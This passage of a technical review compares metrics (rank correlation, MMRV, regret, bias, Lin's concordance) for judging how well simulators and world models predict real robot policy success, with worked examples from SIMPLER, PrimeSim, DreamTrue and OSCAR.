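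Paine and colleagues saw this with three training algorithms. Two of them keep a policy close to the logged behaviour, while the third, D4PG, maximises the estimated value without that constraint. The estimates produced during training were too high on every task, and they were highest for D4PG. On the hardest tasks, which involve steering a simulated humanoid, the D4PG policies had the highest estimates but performed worst. The ranking would have been unaffected if all three algorithms had been overestimated equally. Re-estimating the values with fitted Q-evaluation raised ρ above 0.9 on most tasks for the other two algorithms. On the humanoid tasks, ρ stayed low for D4PG, and therefore also for the policies from all three algorithms taken together.

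Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found a more extreme case on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the action error of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared it with success rates in 930 real rollouts. Lower error should go with higher success, so a perfect ρ here is −1.

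Within each kind of policy, ρ had the right sign and ranged from −0.23 to −0.88. But counting the demonstrations each checkpoint was trained on would have produced correlations about as strong. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, the action error gave no usable information about which was better. Developers often need help with that comparison.

Across kinds of policy, the order was nearly reversed: among the five model lines trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher error tended to succeed more often (ρ = +0.90). The line with the lowest error in that group succeeded in 3 of its 110 rollouts across the whole study, because in 96% of them the arm never left its resting position. This failure never appears in the demonstrations, because the person operating the arm always moved it. Part of the reversal comes from scoring the policies over different numbers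 of future steps. But SmolVLA and π0.5, which were scored over the same number, had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and real success rates of 38% and 73%. Nearly all of that difference came from SmolVLA failing to start.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on order alone. A developer comparing saved versions of one network may reasonably hope that the proxy distorts all their scores in the same way, but has much less reason to expect this when comparing networks with different designs.

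### Critical Interval MSE

Plain action error also weights every moment of a demonstration equally. A gripper carrying a bottle can take many paths through the air, but it has to close in the right place. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the squared error only over the moments that decide the outcome. A vision-language model marks the segments of each recorded demonstration where the robot touches, grasps, inserts or aligns something. The team then smooths the policy's predictions as the robot's controller would, and allows for small differences in timing before comparing the predictions with the demonstrator's actions.

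The main result is the Spearman correlation between error and success over 27 checkpoints that differed in design, size and training, which was −0.87 for the new measure and −0.61 for plain action error. Restricting the error to the marked segments accounted for most of the improvement, reaching −0.78 on its own. Regret@1 improved more. The checkpoint with the lowest plain error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best one, while the checkpoint with the lowest critical-interval error was the best one.

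Huang and colleagues also report results for smaller groups of checkpoints. In one group of five, which differed only in the size of the part of the network that outputs actions, ρ was −0.70 with both measures. Regret@1 was 2.9 points with plain error and zero with the new one, but Pearson's r was worse for the new measure, at −0.60 against −0.75. A paper that reported only ρ would therefore have found no difference between the measures, while r alone would have favoured plain error.

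The 27-checkpoint result compares action error with success in a simulator, which is itself a proxy for real-world success. Huang and colleagues also tested four policies on real robots in each of eight settings, with more mixed results. The new measure had the better ρ in five settings, tied in two and did worse in one. It identified the best policy in four of the eight, against two for plain error. On unplugging a cable in unfamiliar rooms, both measures had a ρ of +0.40, which is the wrong sign. They point out that for two of the four tasks, including unplugging, different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, so a policy could score badly for not imitating the second person's style.

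The new measure is probably an improvement for comparing similar policies on short tasks, but it still relies on recorded demonstrations, so it would also miss an arm that never starts moving.

### Selection scores that account for risk

The argument for order so far assumes that the developer knows what a good selection is, but this depends on the use, as Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*. Someone who can test three policies may only want the best one to be among them. Top-k precision, the share of the truly best k policies that appear in the proxy's top k, is close to a measure of this. On the coke can it is 0.5 for the top two and 1 for the top three. Regret suits someone who is sensitive to large losses.

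Yang and colleagues also argue that a single estimate per policy discards useful information. Their method estimates a probability distribution over each policy's value. It draws many sets of possible true values from these distributions, scores every possible ranking on each set using the user's chosen selection metric, and keeps the ranking with the best average score. In two small simulated problems, this beat ranking policies by their average estimates.

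Cautious developers often rank policies by a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of the plausible range. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this almost always did worse than ranking by the average or even by the optimistic end. A likely reason is that pessimistic ranking puts policies about which little is known near the bottom, and one of those may be the best. Pessimism suits a developer who must deploy a policy untested, but it is less useful for deciding which policies to test.

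For safety-critical uses, Yang and colleagues propose replacing average reward with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst share of attempts, such as the worst 10%. Top-k precision and regret could then measure how well a proxy finds the policies with the best CVaR. They define these versions but don't test them. The change would also add nothing to most current robot comparisons, which score each attempt 0 or 1. With such scores, the success rate determines the CVaR, so a policy with a higher success rate can never have a lower CVaR.

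## Mean maximum rank violation and the view that large ranking errors matter most

Confusing a policy that succeeds 92% of the time with one that succeeds 91% of the time does a developer almost no harm, but confusing a 76% policy with a 29% one could waste months of work. Li and colleagues accept a proxy that gives inaccurate success rates and misorders policies of about equal quality, as long as it doesn't reverse large real differences. They designed MMRV to measure how well a proxy meets this standard.

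### The case against the two correlations

The team objects to Pearson's r because it penalises curved relationships and because it becomes unstable when all the policies perform about equally well on the real robot. For example, the top three coke-can policies succeeded 69, 68 and 64 times in 75 real attempts each, and the simulator ranked them in the opposite order, giving an r of −0.93. If RT-1 (15%) had succeeded 64 times instead of 69, and RT-1 (Converged) 69 times instead of 64, r would be +0.95 with the same simulated scores. Either result could easily come up by chance if the two policies were equally good.

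Spearman's ρ ignores the size of the real differences between policies. One proxy might rank all six coke-can policies correctly except for swapping RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X, whose real results differ by one can. Another might swap only RT-1-X and Octo-Base, whose real results differ by 35 cans. Both proxies get ρ = 0.94, but the second proxy's mistake matters more to someone choosing a policy. MMRV penalizes it more heavily, giving the first proxy 0.004 and the second 0.156.

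### Computing MMRV

MMRV starts from pairs of policies. For policies i and j,

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if (Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ), and 0 otherwise

The condition holds when the proxy and the real tests disagree about whether i did worse than j. The violation is then the difference between their real success rates. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest violation over all the other policies, and then averages over the N policies:

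MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The simulator puts three of the 15 coke-can policy pairs in the wrong order. The real gaps are 0.067 between RT-1 (15%) and RT-1 (Converged), 0.054 between RT-2-X and RT-1 (Converged), and 0.013 between RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X.

| Policy | Violations | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.067, 0.013 | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X | 0.054, 0.013 | 0.054 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.067, 0.054 | 0.067 |
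| RT-1-X | none | 0 |
| Octo-Base | none | 0 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | none | 0 |

The last column sums to 0.188, and dividing by six gives 0.031, the value Li and colleagues published. On the same data, ρ is 0.77, which looks much less impressive.

Because MMRV counts only each policy's largest violation, smaller mistakes may not affect it. If the simulator had ordered RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X correctly but still put RT-1 (Converged) first, MMRV would be the same. MMRV also falls when a study includes policies that are easy to rank. It is 0.063 for the top three policies alone, and adding the three weaker policies, which all have zero violation, halves it.

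The formula is not symmetric, since the gaps come from the real scores. The documentation for the team's released code, *SimplerEnv*, has an example that passes the real scores to the MMRV function first and the simulated ones second. Swapping them would give 0.062 for the coke can instead of 0.031.

### How high MMRV can go

Li and colleagues give the range of MMRV as 0 to 1, but the highest value a proxy can reach is usually much lower and depends on the real results. Every violation is a gap between two real success rates, so neither a single violation nor the average can exceed the gap between the best and worst policies. If all the policies succeed between 85% and 92% of the time, no proxy can have an MMRV above 0.07, even one that ranks them at random.

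For example, the simulator completely reversed the ranking of the top three coke-can policies. The resulting MMRV of 0.063 is the worst possible for those three, yet it would compare well with most published values.

Mean maximum rank violation is highest when a proxy reverses the whole order, because each policy's violation is then its largest gap to any other policy. For the six coke-can policies, those gaps are 0.787, 0.774, 0.720, 0.627, 0.627 and 0.787, which average 0.720. Ranking the six in random order gives about 0.51 on average. A proxy that gives every policy the same score gets 0.276, which is surprisingly good for a proxy that contains no information and results from how the formula handles ties.

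### Tied scores

When a proxy gives two policies the same score, Sᵢ < Sⱼ is false whichever policy is i. Rᵢ < Rⱼ is true only when i is the policy that does worse on the real robot, so the two comparisons disagree only for that policy. The gap between their real results therefore counts against the worse policy only, whereas it would count against both if the proxy reversed their order.

If every policy has the same proxy score, each policy's largest violation is the gap between its real rate and the best policy's. MMRV is then the best real rate minus the average real rate, here 0.920 − 0.644 = 0.276. This is also the average regret from picking a policy at random.

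The direction of the inequality signs is arbitrary, and replacing both "<" signs with ">" changes nothing when there are no ties. With ties, though, using ">" would count the gap against the better policy, and the proxy that gives every policy the same score would get 0.644 − 0.133 = 0.511. Two programs that both appear to implement MMRV can therefore give different results on the same data.

The *SimplerEnv* documentation doesn't state which rule its function follows. A user can find out by passing the function the six real coke-can rates and six equal simulated scores. A result of 0.276 means the function matches the published formula, 0.511 means it uses the opposite inequality, and 0.720 means it counts a tie against both policies.

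The paper's tables don't settle the question. In a drawer-opening test of three policies, RT-1 (Converged) and RT-1 (15%) both succeeded 44.4% of the time in simulation, against 81.5% and 70.4% in reality. The published formula gives a mean maximum rank violation of 0.037, and counting the gap between their real success rates against both policies would give 0.074. The table lists 0.111, which is that gap before averaging.

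The same thing seems to have happened in a table where Li and colleagues apply MMRV to five kinds of scene change, such as lighting and camera position, instead of to policies. All four non-zero values equal the single largest violation, and one of them is 0.125 where the formula gives 0.058. These slips make the simulator look worse than it should and don't affect the paper's main results, but they are a reason to recompute MMRV from the success rates where a paper publishes them.

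### SIMPLER's results

Li and colleagues support their simulator mainly by comparing it with action error on six policies and three Google Robot tasks: picking up the can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The simulator had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average r of 0.924, compared with 0.375 and 0.308 for action error.

The averages use an MMRV of 0.027 and an r of 0.942 for the drawers, but the paper's table of results for each policy gives 0.055 and 0.915. The success rates in that table produce the MMRV of 0.055. Using the table's values would change the simulator's averages to 0.066 and 0.915, which hardly affects the comparison.

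The next table covers all eight tasks, with six policies on each of the first four and three on each of the last four. The last two columns are calculated from the published real success rates.

| Task | Simulator | Action error | Same score for every policy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick coke can | 0.031 | 0.412 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| Move near | 0.111 | 0.408 | 0.272 | 0.572 |
| Open and close drawers | 0.055 | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.697 |
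| Put apple in drawer | 0.000 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.333 |
| Spoon on towel | 0.000 | 0.389 | 0.167 | 0.389 |
| Carrot on plate | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.222 |
| Stack blocks | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Eggplant in basket | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.211 | 0.366 |

The simulator did better than action error on every task, which is strong evidence that it ranks these policies more reliably. Action error got the worst possible MMRV on three tasks. One of them is stacking blocks, where its 0.125 is the lowest number in the column but still the worst possible score, because the best policy stacked the blocks only 12.5% of the time.

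The simulator's MMRV is 0.111 on both the move-near and carrot tasks, but that is about a fifth of the highest possible value on the first and half on the second. On the carrot task, it is only slightly better than the MMRV from giving all three policies the same score. MMRV values from different tasks are hard to compare or average without knowing each task's highest possible value, which papers rarely report.

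The comparison may be a little unfair to action error. The Google Robot data had no public validation set, so Li and colleagues computed the error on training demonstrations. It partly measured how well the policies reproduced examples that some of them had probably already seen. Action error also did badly on the WidowX tasks, where they used validation demonstrations, though they compared only three policies there.

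The team also compared Visual Matching, which copies the look of the real scene, with Variant Aggregation, which averages results over scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting, table surfaces and clutter. Variant Aggregation was worse on average, with an MMRV of 0.143 and an r of 0.778. On the coke can task, MMRV rose from 0.031 to 0.084, while r fell only from 0.976 to 0.960. MMRV rose because the simulation swapped the order of the two weakest policies. Octo-Base succeeded 0.6% of the time in simulation and RT-1 (Begin) 2.2%, although Octo-Base was 16 points better on the real robot.

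MMRV also rose when the team deliberately changed the simulated arm's stiffness and damping from the values fitted to real movements. In two altered settings, their measure of how far the simulated arm strayed from the real path rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and 0.432, and MMRV on the coke can rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100.

### Jumps and plateaus

MMRV changes only when two policies change places or become tied. It can therefore jump after a tiny change in the simulated scores, or stay the same after a large one.

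On "put carrot on plate", Octo-Base succeeded 25.0% of the time on the real robot and Octo-Small 8.3%. In simulation they scored 8.3% and 9.7%, which are probably 6 and 7 successes in 72 runs (24 layouts with three runs each). The MMRV of 0.111 comes entirely from that one-success difference. One more simulated success for Octo-Base would tie the two policies and lower MMRV to 0.056, and two more would lower it to 0. Pearson's r is no steadier here, since the same two successes would raise it from 0.575 to 0.87.

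The 0.111 on the move-near task, which makes up most of the headline average, also comes from a single pair of policies with close simulation scores. Octo-Base scored 4.2% in simulation and RT-1 (Begin) 5.0%, against 35.0% and 1.7% in reality. The simulator missed a 33-point difference, a serious error that a metric ought to reflect. But if RT-1 (Begin) had scored 4.0% in simulation, MMRV would have been 0, even though the simulator would have been just as bad at telling the two policies apart.

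MMRV can stay the same even when the gap between simulated and real success rates changes considerably, as it did in the test of Visual Matching on drawers. Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of real or computer-generated backgrounds, drawer textures and arm textures. In five of the seven, MMRV was 0.087, while the average gap ranged from 19.8 to 32.8 percentage points. The text lists RT-1 (Begin) as one of the three policies, but the detailed results are for RT-1 (15%).

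This is because MMRV had already reached its maximum on half of the test. In six of the seven settings, the simulator wrongly ranked RT-1-X first of the three policies at closing drawers. With these real success rates, that mistake alone gives the highest possible MMRV, 0.173. In five of those six settings, the simulator ranked the policies correctly at opening drawers, which gives an MMRV of 0 and an average of 0.087 across the two tasks. A more realistic scene could not lower the average below 0.087 until the simulator stopped ranking RT-1-X first at closing drawers. That happened only with the real background and both corrected textures, when MMRV fell to 0.050 and the gap to 13.6 points.

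The team also tested 16 combinations of the can's mass, from 10 to 80 grams, and the gripper's friction. MMRV was 0.031 every time, and r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, although these changes moved the policies' success rates by up to 15%. The team then tried six friction settings for the cabinet's joints, and MMRV was 0.055 in five of them and 0.105 in the other. Swapping the ranks of RT-2-X and Octo-Base would produce exactly that increase, and the two were only about two points apart in the main simulation.

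Li and colleagues conclude that the simulator remains useful when its physical settings are imprecise. This is fair for ranking the six policies, which differ widely, but it may not hold for policies that are closer together. The simulated success rates could also still be sensitive to friction.

### What a low MMRV can hide

MMRV ignores where in the ranking a mistake occurs. On five coke-can policies, Isaac Sim and SIMPLER's original simulator had the same ρ, but the original had the better MMRV (0.027 against 0.064) because the two policies it swapped were 7 points apart on the real robot, while the two Isaac Sim swapped were 16 points apart. Yet only Isaac Sim had zero regret. The view that large errors matter most is reasonable for someone who will compare many pairs of policies during a project, but less so when the only decision is which policy to install.

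A low MMRV does put some limit on regret. If the proxy picks policy p and the best policy is b, the proxy has misordered these two, and their real gap is the regret. It counts against both policies, so without ties MMRV is at least 2 × regret / N. Turned around,

regret@1 ≤ N × MMRV / 2

For the coke can, the limit on regret is 0.094 and the actual regret is 0.067. The limit gets looser as the number of policies grows. With six policies, an MMRV of 0.056 allows a regret of up to 0.17, and with twenty it allows up to 0.56.

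Recent papers often report MMRV alongside the correlations. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods that train robots partly on videos of people, compares four methods on four tasks in simulation and on a real arm. Across all 16 combinations of method and task, it reports an r of 0.89, a ρ of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06. That MMRV could come from a single swap between two combinations 48 points apart, or from every combination having a worst violation of 6 points. A list of the misordered pairs with their real gaps would distinguish these cases. Combining the tasks also means that some pairs compare one method's success at placing a mug with another's at fitting a ring over a peg, which no developer needs to rank.

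MMRV also ignores the size of the proxy's own differences between policies. On the coke can task, the simulator puts RT-1 (Converged) 14.7 points ahead of RT-1 (15%), but in real tests it is 6.7 points behind. MMRV would be the same if the simulated lead were only 0.1 points. A developer would probably see a 14.7-point lead as conclusive but do more testing after a 0.1-point lead.

Since only the order of the proxy scores enters the formula, MMRV is unaffected by any shift or compression that preserves the order. When the robot had to open a drawer and put an apple in it, the simulator's MMRV was a perfect 0. But RT-1-X, the best policy, succeeded 40.7% of the time on the real robot and 21.3% in simulation, while RT-1 (Converged) succeeded 18.5% of the time on the real robot and 6.5% in simulation. Li and colleagues recommend reporting r together with MMRV, but halving every simulated success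 rate would change neither number.

They do check the success rates separately. For each policy, they compare the successes and failures in simulation with those on the real robot using a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether two sets of results could plausibly come from the same distribution. They then count the policies with a statistically significant difference, and say this count and MMRV make up for each other's limitations. The test found no significant difference for many tasks and policies. With only 24 to 75 real rollouts per policy, however, it could easily miss a gap of several percentage points.

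## Absolute error and the view that the success rate itself must be right

A policy can rank first among six checkpoints and still not be good enough to use. A robot running the best of the six and handling 200 cans a day will drop or miss about 10 of them if the policy succeeds 95% of the time, and about 60 if it succeeds 70% of the time. Someone can look in occasionally on a robot that fails 10 times a day, but has to stand next to one that fails 60 times.

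The success rate itself matters when people compare a policy with something outside the pool, such as a human worker or a customer's minimum. Suppose the coke-can robot must succeed at least 80% of the time. On the real robot, RT-1 (15%), RT-2-X and RT-1 (Converged) all pass. In SIMPLER, RT-1 (15%) scores 71.0% and RT-2-X scores 78.7%, so only RT-1 (Converged) passes. A developer who trusted the simulated rates would reject the two policies that perform best on the real robot.

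The case for absolute error is even stronger when there is only one policy to test. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are then undefined, and MMRV is 0 whatever the proxy's success rate, so the proxy can be scored only by the difference between its success rate and the real one.

Someone who thinks order is enough can reasonably reply that if the pool includes a policy with a known real success rate, any new policy that beats it in simulation should have a real rate at least as high. This only works if the proxy orders policies correctly near the known one. For example, a developer who knew that RT-1 (15%) succeeds 92% of the time and saw RT-1 (Converged) beat it in simulation would expect RT-1 (Converged) to succeed at least 92% of the time, but its real rate is 85%.

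### Bias, mean absolute error and the fitted line

For each policy, let dᵢ = Sᵢ − Rᵢ be the proxy's success rate minus the real one. The two simplest summaries are

bias = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |dᵢ|

Bias shows whether the proxy is too pessimistic or too optimistic on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the mean absolute error, so the mean absolute error is never smaller than the size of the bias.

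| Policy | Real (%) | Simulated (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 92.0 | 71.0 | −21.0 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7 | 78.7 | −12.0 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 85.3 | 85.7 | +0.4 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0 | 56.7 | −19.3 |
| Octo-Base | 29.3 | 17.0 | −12.3 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 13.3 | 2.7 | −10.6 |
| Average | 64.4 | 52.0 | −12.5 |

The bias is −12.5 points and the mean absolute error is 12.6 points. They are almost equal in size because the simulator underestimates every policy except RT-1 (Converged), which it overestimates by less than half a point.

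The same gap in percentage points is a larger relative error when the real success rate is lower. The simulator underestimates the success rates of RT-2-X and RT-1 (Begin) by similar amounts, but RT-2-X's simulated rate is more than half its real rate, while RT-1 (Begin)'s is a fifth of its real rate.

A fitted line shows whether the error changes with the success rate. If proxy and real rates agreed perfectly, the line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. For the coke can, the line predicting real rates from simulated ones has a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 14 points, so simulated rates are too low by a similar amount across the whole range. In Isaac Sim the slope is 1.65, so the shortfall grows as policies improve.

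Papers should state which success rate the fitted line predicts. Some predict the proxy's rate from the real one, which for the coke can gives a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of −11 points. The slopes from fitting in each direction multiply to r², so they are reciprocals only when the correlation is perfect.

### Limits of agreement

An average error doesn't show how far off the proxy might be for the next policy. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a way to estimate this in 1986, for doctors comparing two instruments that measure the same thing, such as blood pressure. They argued that a correlation is the wrong tool for that job, because two instruments can correlate strongly and still give different readings. Their limits of agreement are

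d̄ ± 1.96 × s, where s = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (N − 1) ]

Here d̄ is the bias and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall between the two limits.

For the coke can, s is 7.6 points, so the limits are −27 and +2 points. If a new policy succeeded 70% of the time in simulation, its real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, even though the simulator's r is 0.976.

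Even this range is too narrow, because s is estimated from only six policies. Allowing for that widens the limits to about −34 and +9 points. The limits also assume that the error is about the same size at every success rate. Bland and Altman recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements to check this.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lawrence Lin's concordance coefficient, from 1989, combines correlation and absolute agreement in one number:

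ρc = 2 s_RS / [ s_R² + s_S² + (S̄ − R̄)² ]

The numerator is twice the covariance, which is the average product of each policy's deviations from the two means. The denominator is the sum of the two lists' variances and the squared bias. Unlike r, ρc falls if we shift the proxy's scores away from the real ones or stretch them. It equals 1 only if every proxy rate equals the real rate, and its absolute value never exceeds that of r.

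For the coke can, the covariance is 0.0956, the variances are 0.0978 and 0.0981, and the squared bias is 0.0155. This gives ρc = 0.1911 / 0.2115, or about 0.90. That seems high for a simulator that is wrong by an average of 12.6 points.

An equivalent formula shows why:

ρc = 1 − (average squared difference between Sᵢ and Rᵢ) / (average squared difference if we paired the two lists at random)

The average squared difference between the simulated and real success rates of the six policies is 0.020. Pairing each simulated rate with the real rate of a randomly chosen policy raises the average to 0.212, because some policies succeed nearly every time and others hardly ever. The coefficient is high because the simulator's errors are small by comparison.

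Removing the two weakest policies shows this. The other four have a bias of −13.0 points and a mean absolute error of 13.2, almost the same as before. But ρc falls from 0.90 to 0.26, because random pairing now gives an average squared difference of only 0.032.

Concordance therefore measures error relative to the spread of success rates among the policies tested. Bias and mean absolute error are better for deciding whether a proxy is accurate enough, because they are in percentage points and can be compared directly with the largest tolerable error.

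### When a test finds no difference

Li, Hsu and colleagues use the Kruskal-Wallis test alongside MMRV to check SIMPLER's success rates. The test ranks all of a policy's real and simulated results together, then compares the average ranks of the two groups to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain. When every result is 0 or 1, this amounts to comparing two success rates.

The test catches errors that MMRV misses. On the published coke-can rates, it gives a p-value below 0.02 for every policy except RT-1 (Converged), while MMRV is only 0.031. These p-values somewhat overstate the evidence because the calculation treats all the simulated rollouts as independent, even though they repeat each layout with different arm colours.

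But a non-significant result doesn't show that two rates are equal. On the task of putting an apple in a drawer, RT-1 (Converged) succeeded in 5 of 27 real rollouts and about 7 of 108 simulated ones. The real rate is almost three times the simulated one, yet the p-value is just above 0.05. On a WidowX task with 24 real and 72 simulated rollouts, the test would miss a 20-point gap (e.g. 60% in reality and 80% in simulation) about half the time.

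Counting significant differences also rewards small studies. With fewer real rollouts, the test finds fewer differences and the simulator looks more accurate.

To show that two rates agree, researchers would have to choose the largest gap they can accept, such as 5 points, and show that the whole plausible range for the true gap falls within that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. With a 5-point limit and a policy that succeeds about 90% of the time, researchers would need around 300 real rollouts for an 80% chance of passing, even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated rollouts. SIMPLER's real tests used at most 75 rollouts per policy.

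### PrimeSim and a rival that underrates the best policies

Several world-model papers from 2026 report absolute error as well as correlations. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, trained a world model on about 30,000 hours of robot recordings and checked its success rates against LIBERO, a physics simulator widely used as a benchmark. They tested eight versions of one policy, whose success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. Each version attempted ten tasks from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in the world model, where it responded to the generated images. A trained classifier counted an attempt in the world model as a success if any generated frame showed the task completed.

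PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO (ρ = 1.00, r = 0.99). Its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 points on average and by 7.0 at most. That average is about as small as anyone could expect, since two separate batches of 300 attempts in LIBERO itself would typically differ by around 3 points.

The team ran the same test on a publicly released video generator that had received further training on LIBERO recordings. Its r was 0.91 and its ρ was 0.90, which many papers would present as a success. But the average gap was 8.3 points, and the error was largest for the best policies:

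| Success rate in LIBERO (%) | Underestimate (points) | Success rate in the rival world model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0 | 12.0 | 67.0 |
| 82.0 | 12.7 | 69.3 |
| 85.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 |

The best of these three policies comes last in the rival world model. Davies and colleagues conclude that a world model that consistently underrates good policies is of limited use for choosing checkpoints. Underrating wouldn't matter for that choice if it kept the policies in order, but here it compressed the scores of three good policies into a range of less than 3 points, where small errors were enough to reverse their order.

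The team then trained a policy further inside PrimeSim. This is a harder test of the success rate, because a policy can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, as the navigation models did when they slid along Habitat's walls. Over 200 training steps, the policy's success rate rose from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO and from 60.1% to 71.9% in PrimeSim. The two success rates never differed by more than 1.6 points, so the policy probably hadn't learned to exploit PrimeSim, at least in this short run.

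All of these results compare a world model with a physics simulator. They show that a world model can reproduce the simulator's success rates to within a few points, but LIBERO's rates might be far from those on a real robot.

### DreamTrue and errors that cancel

World models hallucinate success partly because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. For example, a generated video may show a cup rising with a gripper that missed it. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this. People labelled defects in generated videos, such as objects moving without contact, and the team trained a vision-language model to detect them. The team then altered recorded movements so that the gripper ended up in a slightly different place, generated videos of the results, and trained the world model further with the detector's scores as its reward. On 160 altered movements, the share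 of videos in which people saw an implausible interaction between the robot and an object fell from 48% to 6%.

They then compared DreamTrue with Ctrl-World, an earlier world model, using the RoboTwin physics simulator as the reference. Four policies each attempted three two-armed tasks, such as hitting a block with a hammer, under an easy and a hard visual setting. Each combination had ten attempts, giving 24 success rates. Each world model received the opening images and the full sequence of actions from the simulator, so the policies did not react to the generated video. People who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether the task had succeeded.

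The mean absolute error was 12.9 points for Ctrl-World and 7.1 for DreamTrue. The fitted lines predict each world model's success rate from the simulator's. Ctrl-World's line has a slope of 0.919 and an intercept of 8.7 points, so it predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails, but is about right for one that always succeeds. DreamTrue's line has a slope of 1.032 and an intercept of −0.9 points.

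False successes can only come from attempts that really failed, and weak policies have more of those. Ctrl-World wrongly showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes, and DreamTrue did so for 12. The comparison doesn't show whether DreamTrue's training on altered movements caused the difference, because the two world models also differ in other ways and the team didn't run this test on DreamTrue without that training.

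DreamTrue's bias was +0.4 points, which the paper describes as near zero. But the world model got 23 of the 240 attempts wrong. It showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures, so the errors almost cancelled.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the wrong outcome | 39 of 240 (16.3%) | 23 of 240 (9.6%) |
| Mean absolute error over 24 success rates | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
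| Bias | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

The rows all cover the same mistakes, but the figure shrinks as more attempts are averaged together. Mean absolute errors from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless their success rates cover similar numbers of tasks and attempts. The cancellation also depends on the policies tested. DreamTrue could underestimate the success rates of a stronger set of policies, because there would be fewer failures for it to wrongly predict as successes.

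### World models that make tasks look easier

In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) compared world models with a real robot but reported only r and MMRV. They trained Ctrl-World further on its own long rollouts so that its errors would build up more slowly. Three policies each made five real attempts and 11 generated ones at each of three tasks: putting a banana in a box, putting a block in a bowl, and rotating a marker.

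The further training improved r from 0.796 to 0.822 and MMRV from 0.053 to 0.006. According to a caption in the appendix, both world models tended to make the tasks easier, since the policies scored higher in them than on the robot. Neither r nor MMRV measures this bias, and the paper doesn't report its average size. A developer who looked only at the MMRV would think the world model was almost perfect, and might overestimate how well a policy would perform on the robot.

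The scores in this study also measure partial progress rather than success rate. Bardhan and colleagues split each task into steps (for the banana: reach, grasp, lift, move close, and place inside) and gave a policy credit for each one it completed in order. With only five real attempts, this gives more information than counting successes. But a policy that always carried the banana to the box without letting go would score 80% and have a success rate of zero.

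These two world models and Ctrl-World in the DreamTrue study overestimated how well policies perform, while the video generator in the PrimeSim study underestimated good policies. A developer therefore can't assume that a world model will err in a particular direction.

### What papers report

In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) also used real-robot results and reported absolute error beside the other metrics. They took seven policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real-robot tests, and recreated 65 test sessions for each in a world model, using the recorded first frame and the robot's actions. GPT-5 watched the videos and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The average gap between the real and generated success rates was 1.7 points.

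The next table lists published results, except for the coke-can ρ and mean absolute error, which are calculated from the success rates above. A dash means the paper doesn't report the measure for this comparison.

| Proxy | Reference | r | ρ | MMRV | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, coke can | Real robot | 0.976 | 0.77 | 0.031 | 12.6 |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | 2.8 |
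| Rival video generator | LIBERO simulator | 0.91 | 0.90 | – | 8.3 |
| DreamTrue | RoboTwin simulator | 0.964 | 0.937 | – | 7.1 |
| Ctrl-World | RoboTwin simulator | 0.860 | 0.850 | – | 12.9 |
| OSCAR | Real robots | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.571 (on ranks) | 1.7 |
| Bardhan and colleagues | Real robot | 0.822 | – | 0.006 | – |

OSCAR has a much lower r than SIMPLER but a much smaller error. Its much higher MMRV isn't comparable with the others because Wu and Gao computed it on the policies' ranks from 1 to 7 instead of their success rates, so it can be as high as 6.

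They also tried three ways of giving the world model the robot's movements, and the best one depended on the metric. Feeding in the actions as compressed numbers gave the highest r (0.867). Drawing the robot's skeleton on the video gave the smallest error (1.7 points, against 2.0) and the best ρ and MMRV. The 0.3-point difference in error is too small to mean much with 65 attempts per policy.

OSCAR's 1.7 points might not hold for better policies, partly because its automatic judge, GPT-5, makes mistakes. On 100 real videos with human labels, GPT-5 missed about a third of the successes and counted about a tenth of the failures as successes. At those rates, the mistakes cancel for a policy that succeeds about 23% of the time, but a 70% policy would score about 49% even if the videos were perfect.

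A proxy with a small absolute error may also fail to tell policies apart. The three best coke-can policies succeed 92.0%, 90.7% and 85.3% of the time on the real robot. A "simulator" that gave every policy 89% would have a mean absolute error of 2.8 points on these three, the same as PrimeSim's on its eight policies, but it couldn't help anyone choose between them. So when policies have similar success rates, checking the absolute error can't replace checking the order.

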